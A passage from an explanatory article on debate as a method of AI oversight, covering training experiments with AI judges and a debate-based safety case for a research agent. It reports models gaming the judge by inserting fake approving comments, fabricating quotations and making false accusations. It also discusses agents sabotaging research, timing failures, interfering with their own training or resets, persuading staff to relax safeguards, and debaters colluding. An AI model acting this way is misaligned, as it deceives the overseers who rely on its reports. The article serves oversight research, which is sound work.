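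The formula is indeed wrong, but the correct average is 5. The first move always reaches one end. After that, every two moves give an even chance of reaching the other end, so reaching it takes four more moves on average. The judge reached the right verdict because of a false calculation, and it might also have believed a false calculation presented just as confidently about a correct solution.

Gould and colleagues don't consider their self-play results conclusive. With so few questions, they could easily have missed a small benefit from a stronger critic. Best-of-N selection can only pick from what the model already writes, while training can gradually build up behaviour that was very rare at first. Selection also treats each question separately, so it can't find a trick that works on all of them.

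### A longer test with stronger models

Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in a difficult American school competition, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge got 66.7% of the test problems right when it tried them itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers wanted to imitate a developer that uses its previous model to supervise the next one.

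They tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*:

*MCC = (ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))*

Here *a* is the number of right answers that the judge accepts, *b* the wrong answers it rejects, *c* the wrong answers it accepts and *d* the right answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth. The following invented figures, for 100 solutions of which 75 are right, show what it can reveal:

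| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | Verdicts correct | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model learns to fool the judge | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 0.80 | 85% | 0.58 |
| After | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 0.96 | 77% | 0.24 |

The reward rises, but the answers don't improve. Most answers are right and the judge accepts nearly all of them, so its accuracy drops by only eight points, but the coefficient falls by more than half.

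When a proposer trained alone, the coefficient fell steadily, while the accuracy of the proposer's answers peaked and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. This stability matters because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training.

The peak itself was also slightly higher with debate:

| Training method | Peak accuracy on test problems |
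|---|---|
| Proposer alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Proposer and critic, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Proposer alone, rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% |

Using correct answers gave a score of 77.30. Using the judge's verdicts instead gave 72.63 without a critic and 74.74 with debate. Debate therefore recovered 2.11 of the 4.67 points lost, or about 45%, which the paper reports as the "performance gap recovered".

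The 45% is less certain than the two-point gain because the researchers trained on correct answers only once, compared with three training runs for the lone proposer and four for the debaters. If the single run on correct answers had peaked one point higher, the share recovered would have been 37%, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. The researchers also calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

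Debate also trained the proposer more slowly. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of the training examples improved the proposer's solutions. A model that learns slowly may take longer to discover how to fool the judge. However, the proposer seemed to have finished learning. When the researchers paired proposers with critics from slightly different points in training, the critic's consistent improvement ended after about a quarter of the run, and the proposer's after about 40%. They saw no clear sign of the two sides cycling between honesty and lying, which Irving and colleagues had feared in 2018.

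### What the models learned to do

The lone proposer learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic approving its solution. About 90% of its answers contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by the 60% mark. It also declared problems flawed and used an authoritative tone. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

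When trained with a critic, the proposer didn't learn the impersonation, though it still skipped steps and sometimes blamed the problem. The critic often pointed out real gaps in the reasoning. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. These quibbles won it a few votes but rarely a majority.

The researchers had told some critics to act as honest brokers and confirm any correct solution. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and they behaved the same way regardless of their instructions. This limits what Elasky and colleagues' results imply for training. Their critic could agree with a good solution and earned nothing by attacking it, whereas a critic trained under a divided reward loses if it agrees.

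Rewards also overrode instructions to give wrong answers. A proposer told to do this started with much lower accuracy but recovered to a similar peak, with or without a critic, because it was usually easier to win by solving the problem. The researchers acknowledge that this is a mild test, since a model that had learned to mislead might not drop the habit so easily.

### Keeping the critic from taking over

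Kenton and colleagues report that in the early runs without a word limit, the long-winded critic soon dominated and the accuracy of the answers also collapsed. If the judge rejects everything, right and wrong solutions both get no reward, so the proposer can't learn which are better.

The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for longer ones. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits kept training stable, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

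The 150-word limits may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error to a weak judge. Kenton's team think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless the rules restrain the debaters.

They also trained critics on correct answers to find out what was limiting the critic. A critic that only had to say whether a solution was right learned to do so reasonably well, but one that had to convince the judge of the truth improved slowly. The model could therefore often recognise an error but not persuade the judge of it, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

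### A weaker judge and an extra reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its assessments to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. Its verdicts stayed more reliable with a critic than with a proposer alone, and letting the proposer rebut the critic helped further. The answers also became more accurate with each addition. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced answers nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique but no rebuttal.

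This suggests that replies may be more useful in training than in a single judgment. Elasky's team found that a full debate was no better than one critique, but they tested models that were already trained and left the effect on training open. In Kenton's preliminary runs, a rebuttal also didn't help the normal judge.

The extra reply improved the proposer's solutions but did not make the later speeches honest. In front of the weakened judge, the critic routinely made up quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and both sides used bold type and capital letters.

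### Why two similar experiments sound so different

Wells's team drew attention to judge hacking, and Kenton's to a reduction in reward hacking. Both used mathematics, a weaker judge, a lone proposer for comparison and a run with correct answers. Several differences in design probably matter:

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model at the start | Could already solve most of the problems | Had plenty of room to improve |
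| Limit on a critique | 768 tokens, or roughly 600 words | 50 to 150 words |
| Last word in the longer debate | Critic | Proposer |

Kenton's team think the problems were so easy for Wells's model that Wells's team had to limit its reasoning. Some of the improvement in its answers may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit. The longer critiques and the last word would also have made judge hacking easier.

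The two experiments' findings are more compatible than their headline results suggest. In both, debate produced better answers than training a lone proposer with the weaker judge, and critics hacked the judge when the rules let them. Kenton's team benefited from tight limits, which it adopted after seeing critics hack the judge without them.

Findings conflict on whether the critic needs training. Gould's team found an ordinary critic sufficient, but in Kenton's preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside the proposer gave results no better than a lone proposer. The difference may arise because a long training run gives the proposer time to find the weaknesses of a fixed critic, as it does with a fixed judge, while best-of-20 selection does not. Testing this would require long runs that differ only in whether the critic learns.

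### Tasks without an answer key

Researchers use mathematics because they can count the correct answers. Success there may not carry over to the tasks for which developers would most need debate, such as summarising a long report or planning research, where correct answers can't be counted. When a calculation contains a false step, a critic can point to something definite that it contradicts. But a summary may leave out an inconvenient finding without containing a false sentence, and a judge may struggle to tell whether a complaint about emphasis is sound or merely plausible.

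In mathematics, bad reasoning can also lead to a right answer. Kenton's judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, so a proposer could earn full reward despite bad reasoning. This rule made judging harder too. After a critic exposed a faulty step, the judge still had to consider whether the answer might be right anyway, which could mean solving the problem itself. Debate might work better on a task in which the reasoning counted, but these results don't show that.

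Skill at fooling a judge may carry over to new problems more easily than skill at the task. Kenton's team trained models on a fifth of the problems. The lone proposer's ability to win the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than mathematical ability did in the run with correct answers. The team suggests that this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, training on a few tasks that the judge assesses badly could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

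To measure progress without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful AI judge that plays no part in training. But that judge could miss the same errors as the weaker judge used in training. Zhou found that a judge three and a half times as large as the training judge accepted 57% of the model's wrong answers before the model was trained and 77% afterwards, although the model had never trained against the larger judge. People could check some of the answers instead, but they have biases too.

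Developers would also have to set the word limit without knowing the right answers. They would notice from the rewards if a critic won every exchange. But if a critic used false objections to win somewhat more often than it should, developers could not tell from the rewards alone that it wasn't finding real mistakes.

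## What would have to be shown before relying on debate to oversee AI?

A *safety case* is an argument that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose, broken into claims with evidence for each. For example, a builder planning a wall beside a playground might claim that it won't fall on anyone. He would break this into smaller claims about the footing, the soil and the wind, and give a test result for each. An inspector could then see which claim had the least support.

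Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case for an AI system should be a clear argument that others can check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It considered a mathematical guarantee of safety probably unattainable. Anthropic published several sketches of such arguments and judged that none fully dealt with the risk of sabotage by an AI system.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a developer would have to show if it relied on debate training. Much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they say nobody could make a strong case with current techniques.

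### A research agent in a sealed datacentre

In their example, an AI company uses a language model to do AI research that would take people 5 to 15 days. The model runs as an agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, and it has free use of the computers for perhaps 12 hours before sending back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the model advises staff but can't run code, and it would need its own safety case.

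The agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking data, in ways that the staff couldn't easily detect. It might also send out malicious code or escape, but Buhl and colleagues develop the argument only for sabotage. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. Its error rate stays low while it is in use.
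4. The remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but say that a real safety case should use probabilities. A developer that was 90% confident in each of the four claims, assuming the earlier ones were true, would be only 66% confident that all four were true.

They also define honesty as giving correct answers. An agent that wrote a true but misleading paper would count as honest, so proving the first three claims wouldn't rule out every kind of sabotage.

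### Has the agent learned to debate well?

The first claim is that training has come close to a *global equilibrium*, in which neither debater could do much better with any other strategy. Suppose the two contractors in the garden-wall dispute have polished their speeches until no small change would help either of them. If one of them could still win far more often by learning to test soil, they have reached only a *local* equilibrium.

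A developer would need a proof that models with realistic computing power can play near the equilibrium, evidence that training has levelled off, and a reason to believe that it has levelled off near the best possible play. The theorem about prover-estimator debate, which UK AISI lists among the follow-ups to the sketch, partly supplies the proof, though the computing power it allows for may be enormous.

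Levelling off is easier to observe, and Kenton and colleagues saw signs of it in their mathematics experiment. But their critic probably hadn't reached its best play, because the model could recognise more errors than it could convince the judge of. The researchers don't know why the proposer's accuracy stayed below the level it reached when they rewarded correct answers directly.

The weakest assumption is that training levels off near the best play. Training can get stuck, and a model might avoid exploring behaviour that training would reward. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out and call it a major gap.

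A commenter on UK AISI's post about the sketch argued that fully solving this problem would be almost as hard as aligning the model. The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving for as long as developers trained them, which would make it hard to know when they were good enough.

### Does winning mean telling the truth?

Since the developer has no known correct answers to the questions that matter, Buhl and colleagues defend the second claim indirectly. They imagine a procedure, impractical to run, in which the debaters write out every possible argument and reply, and people (or a model that predicts their judgments) judge how each line of argument ends. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure would, and that the procedure's answers would nearly always be true.

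A proof could support the first part. The main threat to it is an obfuscated argument. Prover-estimator debate is meant to remove that threat when arguments are stable, but Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that arguments about AI research would be stable enough. They say the protocol would return no answer to a question whose arguments were unstable, which would make it less useful but not less safe.

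The second part could fail even if the debaters played perfectly. Suppose the agent argues that staff can leave a monitoring program unattended. It says that the program is reliable, and one judge agrees because the program passed 95% of its tests. It also says that staff can leave a reliable program unattended, and another judge agrees because she takes "reliable" to mean failing once in a million uses. Both judgments are reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the judges understood "reliable" differently. Cross-examination could expose the difference, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

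Some true answers may also depend on experience that no debater can turn into a step-by-step argument, which would limit the questions debate can settle. The bigger danger is that judges will find a false answer convincing.

The weakest assumption behind the second claim is probably that people judge well, and Buhl and colleagues expect this to be among the hardest parts to establish. Training should average out judges' random mistakes but not their systematic ones. The developer could test judges on questions with known answers, though people who do well on mathematics may do worse on research plans. In practice, a model would often replace the human judges, so the developer would also have to show that it predicts their judgments accurately.

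Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, point out that debate rewards models for persuading the judge, which may not be the same as leading her to the truth. The training experiments support this concern, since critics learned to exploit AI judges when the rules allowed it.

A developer can look for some of these problems beforehand. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking that the critic spots errors better than the judge, and that the judge tests what the critic says, before using debate to score answers to a new kind of question. If the answers to those questions aren't known, a developer would have to compare the critic with the judge on similar questions with known answers and hope that the result carried over.

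A commenter on the sketch worried that debates would lead judges to questions unlike any they had considered before, and that the judges might then become confused or accept a bad argument. Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, replied that the team was looking for protocols that report uncertainty when questions differ too much from those people normally answer well.

A later reply compared this to Newtonian physics, whose limits appeared long before anyone had a better theory. Judges might likewise recognise when a question is beyond their understanding. The commenter doubted that people could identify those limits in philosophy, where they often hold on to mistaken ideas. The reply accepted that developers would have to leave some questions unanswered, and that this could be disastrous if competing AI systems gained a decisive advantage from answering them.

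### Does honesty last once the agent is at work?

An agent that was honest throughout training might behave differently in use. The questions may change, or the agent may have behaved well only because it was in training. Buhl and colleagues propose *online training*, in which the developer keeps training the agent while it works. Every action is still debated, on a question such as whether it was the right next step in the research, and the developer updates the model at regular intervals using the same kind of reward as before.

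Online training limits the damage from a change in behaviour, because the next update should start to correct it. Let *h* be the most harm that one decision can do, *k* the number of decisions between updates and *T* the total number of decisions. If the rewards are always right, the agent's total shortfall compared with an ideal agent is at most some multiple of

*h × k × √T*

If *T* becomes 100 times larger, this limit becomes only 10 times larger, so the average harm per decision falls. But if debate leads to the wrong answer in a fraction *ε′* of cases even when the agent plays well, the limit has a second part, proportional to *h × ε′ × T*, which grows as fast as the number of decisions. More training doesn't remove these errors, because the rewards favour them.

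To support the third claim, the developer would have to show that training updates are frequent enough and reach every copy of the model. The claim would fail if the agent could switch off or interfere with its own training. Its weakest assumption, which comes from the second claim, is that debate still rewards the right answers when the questions change. Without this, continued training would not keep the agent honest.

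The finished paper gets a stricter check. The developer trains another version of the model to assess the paper, holds several debates about it, and uses it only if it passes every time. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, it would pass three in a row one time in a thousand. But if the judge always overlooked the paper's flaw, it would pass no matter how many debates the developer held.

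### Can the company live with the remaining errors?

Because nobody can say in advance which errors debate will miss, Buhl and colleagues assume that each missed error is as harmful as it could be, as if a skilled saboteur had chosen it. The developer has to estimate how many bad actions it would take for an agent to sabotage a piece of research, and show that the agent is unlikely to get away with that many in one run.

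Suppose a run consists of 10,000 actions and the agent makes an undetected error once in every 10,000 actions on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of enough errors for sabotage is:

| Bad actions needed | Chance in one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 10 | About 1 in 9 million |

Buhl and colleagues, using a term from Christiano, call a setting *low-stakes* if a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. In a *high-stakes* setting, a single act can be catastrophic, so a low error rate gives much less protection. If the agent made one error in a million actions, a run of 10,000 actions would have a 1% chance of containing an error. Over 100 runs, the chance of at least one error would be 63%. Online training doesn't help much either, because it corrects the agent only after the damage is done.

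The table also assumes that errors occur at random. UK AISI's research agenda warns that a sufficiently advanced model might instead control when it fails. Over 1,000 runs, the error rate in this example allows 1,000 errors. An agent that could choose when to make them might put ten into each of 100 runs and none into the rest, sabotaging one paper in ten without changing its average error rate. The developer therefore needs a limit that holds for each run, not just on average.

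Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from building a plan over many runs. This could fail if the agent interfered with the reset, or if identical copies arrived at the same plan without communicating. The agent might also become more capable through online training and need fewer bad actions, or mislead researchers gradually with statements that are technically true.

In the discussion, one author called the low-stakes claim the weakest part of the sketch. The author was especially concerned that the company might not keep to the planned safeguards, because the agent might persuade staff to relax them or interfere with its own training. The team had spent less time on this claim because they eventually wanted an argument for high-stakes settings, which would look quite different.

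One commenter doubted that much time would pass between AI systems becoming capable enough to help with research and becoming too capable to contain. In reply, the author was more hopeful that, for a while, other safeguards could contain such systems and debate could catch subtler sabotage. If so, a company could use a fairly early system, under tight restrictions, for research on making later ones safe.

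For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating possible actions before the agent takes any. They also hope that people make fewer mistakes when judging the most serious errors, so that the errors people miss do little harm. They are far from confident in either idea.

### If the debaters cooperate

Two debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's mistakes. The sketch acknowledges this worry and replies that a debater who deliberately ignores a flaw gives up the reward for pointing it out. Evidence that the debaters aren't passing up reward would therefore be evidence against cooperation, but nobody yet knows how to get it. The sketch says little about cooperation between the debaters and an AI judge, though it suggests that a much less capable judge might be unable to take part.

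Kenton and colleagues explain in their post about the mathematics experiment why this matters more for some uses of debate than for others. They start with models that are not misaligned enough to cooperate against the judge, and try to train them so that they stay that way. A developer using debate to monitor models it already suspects of being misaligned can't assume they won't cooperate. Kenton and colleagues therefore recommend training models to debate first, then holding occasional debates to catch bad behaviour.

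### Do developers use debate?

As of October 2026, no developer appears to have said publicly that it uses debate to train the models it releases. Companies don't publish everything about their training, so some may use it without saying so.

Google DeepMind has tested debate on competition mathematics, using a model similar to one of its commercial ones. This was a research experiment, and Kenton and colleagues don't claim that the company uses debate in its products. They expect developers to rely increasingly on existing AI systems to score new ones during training, which would give debate an obvious role.

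Debate also slowed training and made the software more complicated in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. When a single model plays both roles, learning one might interfere with learning the other, but using two models would double the memory needed. The researchers next want to try tasks without clear right answers and to stop debaters from exploiting the judge in later speeches.
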